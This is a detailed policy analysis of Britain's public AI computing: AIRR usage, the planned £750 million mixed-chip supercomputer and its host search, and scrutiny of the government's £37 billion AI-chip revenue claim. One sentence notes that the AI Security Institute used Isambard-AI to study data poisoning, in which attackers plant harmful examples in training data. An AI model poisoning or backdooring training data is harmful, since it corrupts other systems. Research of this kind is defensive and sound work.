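London Economics, a consultancy, evaluated the AIRR's first phase for the government and found that 43 universities had run 414 projects (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). Around two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. This is only modest evidence of the benefits, because people who receive free computing time have a reason to speak well of it.

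Most projects are small. A newcomer can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours, and a small company developing a product up to 20,000, to use within three months. The company's allowance is enough to run nine GPUs continuously. The largest standard grants, for which applications closed in January, offered up to 150,000 hours over six months, enough to run 34 GPUs continuously, or 0.6% of Isambard-AI.

Astronomical AI, a small British company, has used Isambard-AI to train software that helps doctors diagnose lung cancer and plan radiotherapy, according to DSIT. The AI Security Institute has used it to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Hazell (2026) writes in *UK Sovereign AI* that the startup Doubleword runs inference there at 90–95% lower cost than other leading providers. Hazell, who works for the Bristol centre that runs the machine, does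 not explain how Doubleword accounts for publicly funded computing time.

London Economics found that the AIRR had enough capacity during the period it studied, but that demand was getting close to the limit. One reason is that the government now gives startups computing time through its Sovereign AI unit.

The case for a larger machine is weaker if it relies on a forecast by another consultancy, Technopolis. Salmon reports that Technopolis expects British demand for AI computing to grow from 33–40 billion GPU-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Technopolis also estimates that national facilities meet around 15% of current demand, which would be at least 5 billion GPU-hours. If every AI chip in Isambard-AI, Dawn and Zenith ran nonstop all year, they would supply about 62 million GPU-hours. Either at least one of the estimates is badly wrong, or they measure different things.

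### The new design

DSIT's July notice to possible hosts describes a planned machine with a central "spine" of general-purpose AI chips from an established supplier. Engineers will add modules of hardware specialised for inference around the spine. The machine will also have storage, a fast network to connect the parts, and software to divide work among them.

The AIRR already contains chips from three makers, but in separate machines. A researcher can train a model in Bristol and copy it to Cambridge, but cannot easily have the two machines share each step of a calculation. In the new machine, one job could move between different makers' chips many times a minute.

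DSIT wants the supercomputer to handle large-scale inference and "agentic workflows", in which an AI model carries out a long task by running other programs and using the results to choose the next step. Traditional simulation will mostly run on the separate Edinburgh supercomputer.

The supercomputer may also include a quantum module. Quantum computers could eventually calculate some properties of molecules that ordinary computers can only approximate. The rest of the machine would do everything else. DSIT says it may provide extra money for the module, so the £750 million may not cover it.

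### One job on a mixed machine

Suppose a chemist asks an AI agent to look for a better battery material. At each step, the agent reads 10,000 tokens of papers and test results and writes 500 tokens about what to try next. It runs Llama 3 70B on a GPU like those in Zenith.

The GPU reads the 10,000 tokens in 1.4 seconds at a thousand trillion operations a second. Writing the answer is slower because it depends on memory speed. Each of Zenith's GPUs fetches data from memory at 8,000 gigabytes a second, so it needs 17.5 milliseconds to fetch the model's 140 gigabytes of weights for each new token, and 8.75 seconds to write the whole answer.

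Suppose the GPU does the reading, and a specialised module does the writing ten times as fast as the GPU would. The GPU first has to send the module its key-value cache, the intermediate results from reading. For 10,000 tokens this is about 3.4 gigabytes, which takes 0.07 seconds to send over a 50-gigabyte-per-second link like Zenith's.

| Stage | GPU alone | GPU and specialised module |
|---|---|---|
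| Reading the question | 1.40 s | 1.40 s |
| Moving the cache | none | 0.07 s |
| Writing the answer | 8.75 s | 0.88 s |
| **Total** | **10.15 s** | **2.35 s** |

The mixed system finishes the step about four times as fast. If the agent takes 100 steps like this, and each depends on the last, the chemist waits four minutes instead of 17.

Another researcher might want the same model to summarise a million papers of the same length. Nobody is waiting for any particular summary, so the GPU can batch 40 papers together. Writing then takes only 0.43 seconds per paper, while reading still takes 1.4 seconds because it already keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy. Even an infinitely fast writing module would cut the GPU's time by only 24%. For this kind of job, a specialised chip has to be cheaper or use less energy, because extra speed helps little.

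These are rough calculations for one fairly old model, but they suggest that the new machine will be most useful for agents and other work in which people or programs wait for answers. Researchers with large batches of documents may be better off using the spine.

### The effort of combining chips

Moving data takes only about 3% of the total time in the chemist's job. If the link were a tenth as fast, the transfer would take nearly as long as writing the answer.

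Software is a bigger problem, as Zenith illustrates. PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building AI models, works much the same on AMD's GPUs as on Nvidia's, and Cambridge tells users that code written for Nvidia generally runs unchanged. But researchers who write their own GPU code must rebuild it with AMD's compilers. On Zenith, a common tool for launching PyTorch jobs works only within a single node because communication between nodes fails. AMD is a large company that has spent years on its software, so users of a startup's first chip will probably have more trouble.

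The host could spare most researchers this work by running popular models as a service. They would send in text and get answers back without needing to know which chip produced them. The chip's maker would adapt each model once, instead of hundreds of research groups each doing so. This would not help scientists who design new kinds of model, an important group of AIRR users.

The new machine's software also has to keep the chips busy. On Zenith, a program called a scheduler reserves GPUs for one job at a time. If the new machine reserved both a GPU and a writing module for the chemist, the GPU would be idle 40% of the time and the module 63%. The software has to fill those gaps with other people's work without making the chemist wait. Companies such as Callosum are developing software for this, but a national service with hundreds of different users is a hard place to try it.

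The government will also need a new way to allocate computing time. It currently allocates GPU-hours, but an hour on an optical server is not equivalent to an hour on a GPU. If officials set the conversion rate between them badly, researchers will overuse one kind of chip and leave another unused.

### The search for a host

According to BTW Media, DSIT began looking for a host on 17 July. It asked for a British research organisation that had run large computers for users across the country. Commercial data-centre companies could take part only as partners. The universities of Bristol, Cambridge and Edinburgh are obvious candidates, but DSIT has not published a list of those that replied by the 10 August deadline.

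The host needs to provide:

- up to 10 megawatts of power for phase 1, which is due to open in early 2028 with the AMC chips and some additional computing capacity
- 20 to 30 megawatts in total for phase 2, which will complete the machine in the financial year 2029/30
- space and cooling for densely packed servers throughout the machine's life
- fast connections to Britain's research networks
- staff who can run a secure national service and get unfamiliar hardware to work.

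The host will run the site, but the government will decide who can use the machine. DSIT also asked about local electricity prices, regional benefits and whether the site could expand further. Hosts have until December 2028 to obtain the required security certificates, although phase 1 should open many months earlier.

The July notice did not commit the government to anything. DSIT planned to question the most promising organisations, then invite a shortlist to apply in a further selection process. The Technology Secretary was to make the final choice, but Burnham has since abolished that job. The government does not appear to have said who will choose instead, though Reynolds is the most likely person. It had not announced a shortlist or a host by early December.

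That leaves little more than a year before phase 1 is due. Bristol's team assembled Isambard-AI in under two years, while TweakTown says a project of that size typically takes about three. London Economics called the speed of the AIRR's first phase "remarkable". Isambard-AI uses about 5 megawatts, half what phase 1 may need. The early 2028 date is therefore realistic only for a host that already has most of the power and a building it can adapt.

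A delay at the site would also hurt the chip companies. If their hardware was ready first, they would have to wait to show it to researchers while Nvidia released another generation of GPUs. The government could reduce this risk by installing the first AMC servers in Bristol or Cambridge, but it has not announced such a plan.

Electricity will add a lot to the cost. At 20p per kilowatt-hour, running the machine at 20 to 30 megawatts all year would cost £35 million to £53 million, or £175 million to £263 million over five years. The higher five-year figure is about a third of the purchase price. DSIT says only that it may allocate extra money for running costs.

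### The £250 million purchase

The government plans to spend another £250 million on specialised hardware for phase 2, which is more than the AMC. It says the money will go on chips "as the most promising technologies mature". It does not appear to have opened a competition or published a specification yet.

Buying in two rounds is sensible because officials can see how the first chips perform before ordering more, but the timetable leaves them little time to learn. A large order takes roughly a year to make, deliver and install, so officials would have to order by early 2029 for phase 2 to open by March 2030, the end of that financial year. If phase 1 opens on time, they will have about a year of results by then. If a design mistake delays an AMC chip by six months, they will have only half that. If they want phase 2 to open in spring 2029, they will have almost no results before ordering.

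They could split the £250 million into several smaller orders. They would then have more evidence when placing the later ones, but smaller orders usually mean higher prices and would be less useful to a company trying to book capacity at a foundry.

British firms will also find it harder to compete for this purchase than for the AMC. By 2028 or 2029, Nvidia will probably be selling several kinds of inference chip, and other American companies will have had years to improve theirs. A British firm that has delivered a working system to the AIRR will have an advantage, because the host will already know how to run it, but one that has not will struggle to justify another government purchase.

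### How much could reach British firms

Starmer called the £400 million for specialised chips "a generational opportunity to some of our most promising startups", Computer Weekly reported. British firms have won £146.8 million of it so far, and the rest depends on the later purchase.

| British share of the £250m purchase | Total for British chip firms | Share of the £750m |
|---|---|---|
| none | £147m | 20% |
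| half | £272m | 36% |
| all | £397m | 53% |

A result between none and half seems most likely, given the competition and the limits on favouring domestic suppliers. British chip firms would then receive about £150 million to £270 million. If half of that went to their suppliers, mostly abroad, the firms would keep roughly £75 million to £135 million, or 10–18% of the machine's budget, for their own engineers and research.

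The other £350 million will pay for the established supplier's hardware, the data centre and related infrastructure. New data centres often cost around $10 million per megawatt, so a 30-megawatt building could take about £225 million and leave only £125 million for the supplier's hardware. British builders and electricians would do much of the construction work. A host that already had a suitable building would leave more money for the hardware, and that money would almost certainly go to an American chip company.

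On these assumptions, foreign suppliers would receive roughly £390 million to £450 million, or more than half of the £750 million. This estimate depends heavily on the cost of the building, and DSIT has not yet agreed with a host how to pay for it.

Smaller British companies could also benefit. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reports that StackHPC, a small British firm, supplied the software for Zenith, while AMD and Dell supplied the hardware. The £750 million machine needs more complicated software to coordinate several kinds of chip, so a British firm could win a larger role there. DSIT has not given a separate budget for this software.

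### How it compares with other machines

The government says the machine will be one of the most advanced in the world when complete. It would be large for a public research computer. El Capitan in the United States, which ranked second in June, uses about 30 megawatts, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). China's top-ranked LineShine uses 42 megawatts. Europe's fastest machine, JUPITER in Germany, performs 1 exaFLOPS on the high-precision test, nearly five times as much as Isambard-AI.

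A high position in the TOP500 ranking would not last long. Isambard-AI was 11th in November 2025 and fell to 15th within a year, while Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. The new machine might also rank badly even if it was excellent at AI, because TOP500 tests high-precision arithmetic, which inference chips have little use for.

Ministers have a similar problem with their target of 420 exaFLOPS for the AIRR by 2030. The AIRR needs almost 400 exaFLOPS more. The new machine, its largest planned addition, would need about three times Isambard-AI's computing power per megawatt to supply all of that from 30 megawatts. Newer GPUs may come close. But the target measures only arithmetic speed, so a good inference chip might help researchers a great deal and add little to the total. If officials focus too much on the target, they will buy more GPUs. The speed and cost of producing tokens would be a better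 measure.

Private AI data centres are much larger than the AIRR machine. Hazell reports that Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing power, has committed roughly £1.7 billion to bring its British capacity to 65 megawatts by 2027. This would give Nebius at least twice the AIRR machine's power, nearly three years earlier. Nebius is spending about £26 million per megawatt, compared with £25 million to £38 million for the AIRR machine, so the government's budget is plausible. The largest American AI companies are building single sites of a gigawatt or more, over 30 times the AIRR machine's power.

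The machine therefore cannot make Britain competitive in training the largest models. Hazell argues that public computers still matter because a country that rents its AI from abroad can suddenly lose access to it. Hazell cites Anthropic, which in June withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from all customers after a US export order banned foreigners from using them.

A public supercomputer offers some protection against this. Researchers could still run any model whose weights they had already downloaded, even if American cloud companies refused to serve them. But the machine could not have kept Fable 5 available, because only Anthropic and its cloud partners had the weights. It would also need American spare parts and software updates for its spine, no matter who designed the chips in the modules around it.

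## The £37 billion figure

Ministers hope that public orders for British chips will lead to much larger sales worldwide. Kendall said that if British firms won 5% of a $1 trillion market for AI chips, they would take in $50 billion a year, or about £37 billion. The whole British semiconductor industry had revenue of about £10.6 billion in 2024/25.

### How an "if" became a target

Kendall first used the figure in her RUSI speech in April. *UK Government Announces Plans to Grow National AI Infrastructure* (Chandler, 2026) quotes her as saying "If Britain could secure just 5% of this market". Officials put the line in their press release on 8 June, and Kendall repeated it the next day in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*. The figure is 5% of the market's value, not a forecast of Britain's share. Neither she nor her officials appear to have explained why they chose 5%, and a 2% share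 would have given £15 billion.

Some news sites made the claim sound more certain. The Stack's *UK gov't teases new "AI hardware plan"* described the £37 billion industry as something the government planned to build. Stan wrote that the plan targeted 5% of the global chip market, omitting the condition and the fact that the figure referred only to AI chips. Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* kept the condition but changed the date to 2030. Its heading, "The £50bn payback", also gave the dollar figure in pounds, which overstated the amount by about a third. City AM's *Liz Kendall hails 'Brit-maxxing' as Labour bets £1.1bn on AI chip race* quoted Kendall accurately.

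In the plan itself, the UK government sets three goals: to build globally competitive AI hardware companies, to get as much British technology as possible into AI systems, and to make Britain one of the leading places to develop AI hardware. These goals have no numbers or dates, and the plan contains no target for revenue, jobs or market share, so it would be hard to show that the government had failed to meet them.

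In its *Advice on building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025), the Council for Science and Technology suggested launching 50 new AI chip products in five years. Ministers did not adopt this measurable goal in the plan. To bring in £37 billion a year, 50 products would have to earn an average of £740 million each.

### The forecasts behind $1 trillion

The UK government has used the figure of $1 trillion for two different markets. The June press release gives it as the size of the AI chip market in the early 2030s, while the plan, published the same day, gives it as the size of the whole semiconductor market by 2030. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade also used it for the whole market in December.

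The figure for the whole market comes from McKinsey's *The semiconductor decade*, a 2022 consultancy forecast. McKinsey started from sales of about $600 billion in 2021 and assumed growth of 6% to 8% a year.

The government gives no source for the AI chip figure in its press release, but one can be reconstructed. The Council for Science and Technology expects the AI chip market to grow by 30% a year and to make up over half of the $1 trillion semiconductor market in 2030. At that rate, an AI chip market of $500 billion in 2030 would pass $1 trillion in 2033. The council took its 30% from three companies that sell market reports, so the growth rate ministers quote most often has a fairly weak basis.

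Newer forecasts are higher. McKinsey's *Computing to propel chip boom* puts the whole chip market at $1.6 trillion in 2030. Index.vn's *TSMC raises global chip market forecast to $1.5 trillion* reports that TSMC expects AI and high-performance computing to account for 55% of that $1.5 trillion, or about $825 billion.

| Market | Forecast size | 5% of it |
|---|---|---|
| All semiconductors in 2030, forecast from 2022 | $1,000bn | $50bn |
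| All semiconductors in 2030, newer McKinsey forecast | $1,600bn | $80bn |
| AI chips in 2030, Council's forecast | over $500bn | over $25bn |
| AI and high-performance computing in 2030, TSMC's forecast | $825bn | $41bn |
| AI chips in the early 2030s, Kendall's figure | $1,000bn | $50bn |

Part of McKinsey's increase comes from a new way of measuring the market, according to Bits&Chips' *Rethinking the chip market pushes 2030 estimate to $1.6T*. The old method put the 2024 market at $630 billion to $680 billion, and the new one puts it at $775 billion. That difference would raise a forecast of $1 trillion to no more than about $1.2 trillion. The rest of the increase comes from faster growth.

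Recent sales also suggest that Kendall's market size is reasonable. The National CIO Review's *Semiconductor Market Revalued as AI Drives Significant Growth* reports the research firm Gartner's estimate that AI chips brought in about $200 billion in 2025. If sales grew by 30% a year, they would reach about $1 trillion in 2031. Nvidia's data-centre sales alone are now running at about $430 billion a year, although that includes networking equipment and complete systems. The AI chip market could therefore reach $1 trillion before 2030.

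It could also shrink. Chip sales fell by about a third in 2001, when the dotcom boom ended, and today's demand depends on a few companies continuing to spend record amounts on data centres.

The figure also calls for caution because competition could lower chip prices. The Council for Science and Technology argues that no supplier can keep a 90% market share and a 75% gross margin for long, and that Britain could benefit when the market opens up. But a chip that costs $25 to supply sells for $100 at a 75% margin and $50 at a 50% margin. The competition that lets British firms in could therefore halve prices, and the market would then keep its value only if buyers bought twice as many chips.

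### What the sector study counted

The £10.6 billion figure comes from the Perspective Economics study that the government published with the plan. The researchers looked for "dedicated" companies, which specialise in designing, developing or making semiconductors, or supply materials only to that industry. Each company needed at least one technical employee in Britain. The researchers used an AI model to sort companies by their place in the supply chain and checked the results by hand. They also surveyed companies and interviewed 38 people from industry, universities and government.

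The total excludes the revenue of another 408 companies for which semiconductors are only part of the business. It is partly an estimate because small British companies do not have to publish their revenue.

Officials were careless in reporting the results. Their June press release gave 297 dedicated firms, a 9% rise in revenue and a 7% rise in employment. DSIT's *Semiconductor Sector Study 2026* (2026) gives 295 firms, a 7% rise in revenue and a 9% rise in employment. The study is right about employment, because a rise from about 15,000 people to 16,350 is 9%. DSIT revised the study in September and withdrew the original PDF as out of date.

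The 7% rise in revenue is for the same companies over two years, from £9.6 billion in 2022/23 to £10.3 billion in 2024/25, or 3.6% a year. The other £0.3 billion in the total comes from companies that the researchers had not counted before. World chip sales grew by about 12% a year between 2022 and 2025, so the British industry grew more slowly than the world market during an AI boom.

Perspective Economics based its forecasts on ten years of revenue figures from 40 companies, which had grown by an average of 8% a year. It used 8% as the high-growth case and added slower cases of 6% and 4%. Only companies that had survived for ten years could provide these figures, so the average probably overstates the industry's growth. Even the 4% case is faster than the 3.6% that the same group of companies actually achieved.

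The government expects revenue of about £14 billion in 2030 on current trends and £17 billion in the high-growth case. TechWorks' *Powering Tomorrow* (2026), a summary by an industry body that worked on the study, says revenue "could exceed" £17 billion. Exceeding £17 billion would take growth of more than 8% a year, over twice the recent rate.

In the survey, 83% of companies expected to grow over the next three years, and 47% expected to grow by more than 20% a year. Only about 65 companies answered the question, and a small company can grow by 20% much more easily than Arm can. In the previous survey, 38% expected to grow that fast, but the industry as a whole grew far more slowly.

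### The growth it would take

Raising revenue from £10.6 billion to £37 billion in seven years, by 2031/32, would take growth of about 20% a year.

| Growth each year | Revenue in 2031/32 | Year it would reach £37bn |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% (recent rate) | £13.6bn | about 2060 |
| 6% (study's middle case) | £15.9bn | about 2046 |
| 8% (study's high case) | £18.2bn | about 2041 |
| 20% | £38.0bn | about 2032 |

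This calculation understates the growth required, because the £10.6 billion and the £37 billion cover different products. The industry's present revenue includes power chips for cars, components for defence, and machines for making chips. Kendall's £37 billion would come from AI chips alone. The study does not appear to give a separate figure for AI chips. If AI chips made up a quarter of current revenue, which is probably an overestimate, revenue from them would have to grow by about 46% a year.

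British firms also cannot compete for the whole $1 trillion, because the Council for Science and Technology counts memory as part of the AI chip market and Britain has no large memory maker. Memory makes up about 28% of all semiconductor sales. If its share of the AI chip market is similar, British firms would need about 7% of the rest to reach 5% overall.

Britain's specialist fabs can contribute only a small part of the £37 billion. The Council for Science and Technology expects the entire world market for power semiconductors, one of their strengths, to be worth $50 billion to $60 billion in 2030. British firms would have to win almost all of that market to earn $50 billion from it. Most of the money would therefore have to come from processors and the networks that connect them.

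Kendall's promise of "tens of thousands" of jobs is consistent with the current industry's revenue of about £650,000 per employee. At that rate, an industry with revenue of £37 billion ($50 billion) would employ about 57,000 people, 41,000 more than today. But successful AI chip companies need far fewer people for the same revenue. Nvidia's revenue was about $3.6 million per employee in its fiscal year 2025, and at that level a British industry would need only about 14,000 people to reach $50 billion.

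### Whose revenue counts

Companies with headquarters abroad already earn half of the British industry's revenue, according to the UK government's sector study. Perspective Economics counted Arm as British because its headquarters are in Cambridge. Arm earns almost 25% of the total, so if it were counted as foreign because its owner is Japanese, the British share would fall from half to about a quarter.

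Arm shows how much depends on the definition. At its latest quarterly rate, it earns about $5.8 billion a year worldwide. Counting all of that would provide 12% of the $50 billion without any chip sales by startups. But much of that revenue comes from smartphones, and the Council for Science and Technology points out that most of Arm's employees work outside Britain.

Royalties also create a double-counting problem. When a company sells a processor that contains an Arm core, the price already includes Arm's royalty. Market forecasts usually add up the sales of finished chips, so Arm's royalties are not a separate part of the $1 trillion.

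Ministers appear relaxed about foreign ownership. The plan aims to attract valuable work to Britain from "both UK and internationally headquartered firms". This is sensible if the aim is jobs, because an engineer at AMD's design centre in Cambridge pays British taxes too. It does less for the sovereignty that Kendall wanted, since AMD's American managers could move the work abroad.

A British chip designer would also have to pay a large part of its revenue to foundries, memory makers and other suppliers, nearly all of them abroad. If its gross margin were 50%, these suppliers would get £18.5 billion of £37 billion in sales. At Nvidia's margin of about 75%, they would still get more than £9 billion.

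The British industry adds £7.5 billion to the economy from £10.6 billion of revenue, or 71p for every pound. That is a higher share than most chip sellers would add, partly because Arm licenses designs and pays for very little manufacturing. If the industry shifted towards selling chips, its revenue could grow much faster than its contribution to the economy.

### From a public order to world sales

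The government is more confident about how growth will happen than Kendall was about its size. The AI Hardware Plan says that testing British chips in public computers "will drive further adoption at hyperscale in AI Growth Zones and globally". For this to happen, the chips have to work, commercial customers have to follow the government, and the chip companies have to raise enough money and hire enough engineers to supply those customers.

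The December contracts with Fractile, OLIX and Lumai are a start, but the AIRR will not run their chips until early 2028. If British firms together sold $1 billion of AI chips that year, their sales would have to grow by 166% a year for four years to reach $50 billion in 2032. Nvidia's data-centre business grew slightly faster than that, but only for two years (fiscal 2023 to 2025), and it already had the customers and software.

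There is reasonable evidence that a first customer helps. TechWorks lists weak domestic demand among the industry's main problems and says that companies without early customers struggle to prove their products, earn revenue and attract investors. It also wants the government to buy more from British firms in defence, energy and space. Its members would benefit from those orders, but the problem is real for a company like Lumai, which has a working system but few customers.

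It is less clear that other customers will follow. A server that breaks down once a week is tolerable in a research computer, but a cloud company may lose customers over it. Before it had a government contract, Fractile agreed to supply Anthropic, which suggests the largest buyers can judge a new chip for themselves. A good result in the AIRR would probably matter more to a smaller data-centre company that cannot afford its own tests.

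British semiconductor firms know how to sell abroad. For half of the exporters in the government's survey, exports made up more than 75% of sales from their British operations. Trade figures show that the industry's exports have risen by 23% since 2023, but the increase came from measuring and testing equipment, not processors.

Money is less of an obstacle than it was, at least for the best-known startups. Nugent reports that European companies working on AI computing, hardware and data centres raised €4.3 billion in 2025, up from €1.6 billion in 2024. The Council for Science and Technology estimates that an advanced chip costs $50 million to $100 million to design and about $100 million to manufacture, well below older estimates from International Business Strategies. If the council is right, Fractile's November round could pay for three or four chips.

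Engineers may be harder to find. About two-thirds of the design companies in the survey named a shortage of talent as a barrier to growth, and several said senior engineers were especially scarce. The Council for Science and Technology calculates that 50 new AI chips would require 5,000 designers, on top of the 7,000 the industry already needed over five years. If one in ten of Britain's electronics graduates became chip designers, universities would supply only 4,500 in that time.

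Even a company that overcomes these obstacles may not stay independent. Several survey respondents said that successful British fabless companies usually get taken over. TechWorks also says that foreign buyers acquire too many promising firms before those firms grow large.

Kendall and Perspective Economics drew opposite lessons from Inmos, the state-backed chipmaker of the 1970s. Kendall credited it with starting the semiconductor industries of Bristol and South Wales, and said that some of its former engineers went on to help build Arm. Perspective Economics treated it as a warning, because Britain lost its place in the memory market and new memory companies may now move abroad for funding. Both are right, since the engineers stayed in Britain even though the company did not. But Arm took decades to become Britain's most valuable company, so Inmos is a better argument for patience than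 for reaching £37 billion in the early 2030s.

### Whether the plan is big enough

The £400 million for specialised chips is about 1% of £37 billion, and the government will spend it over several years. A small public order can still be useful if it persuades others to buy, but private customers would have to provide almost all the revenue. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in $50 billion in about six weeks.

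Companies that expect to benefit from the plan are less worried about its size. Joost Verbek of Oriole Networks told Raconteur that the direction of policy mattered more than the exact amount, and called the plan "a strong foundation". He added that Britain would need to keep investing, particularly in large installations. DSIT told Raconteur that the plan supports companies at every stage, from invention to growth.

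TechWorks considers existing innovation grants too small, short-term and scattered for hardware companies. It wants long-term investors who understand semiconductors and a clear decision about where Britain should compete, not just more grants. Others in the industry told Perspective Economics that they wanted specific objectives and targets for the next three to five years.

A target far below 5% would still be ambitious. One per cent of a $1 trillion market would be worth about £7.4 billion a year, equal to 70% of the British semiconductor industry's current revenue. Half a per cent would be £3.7 billion, more than Arm now contributes to that revenue.
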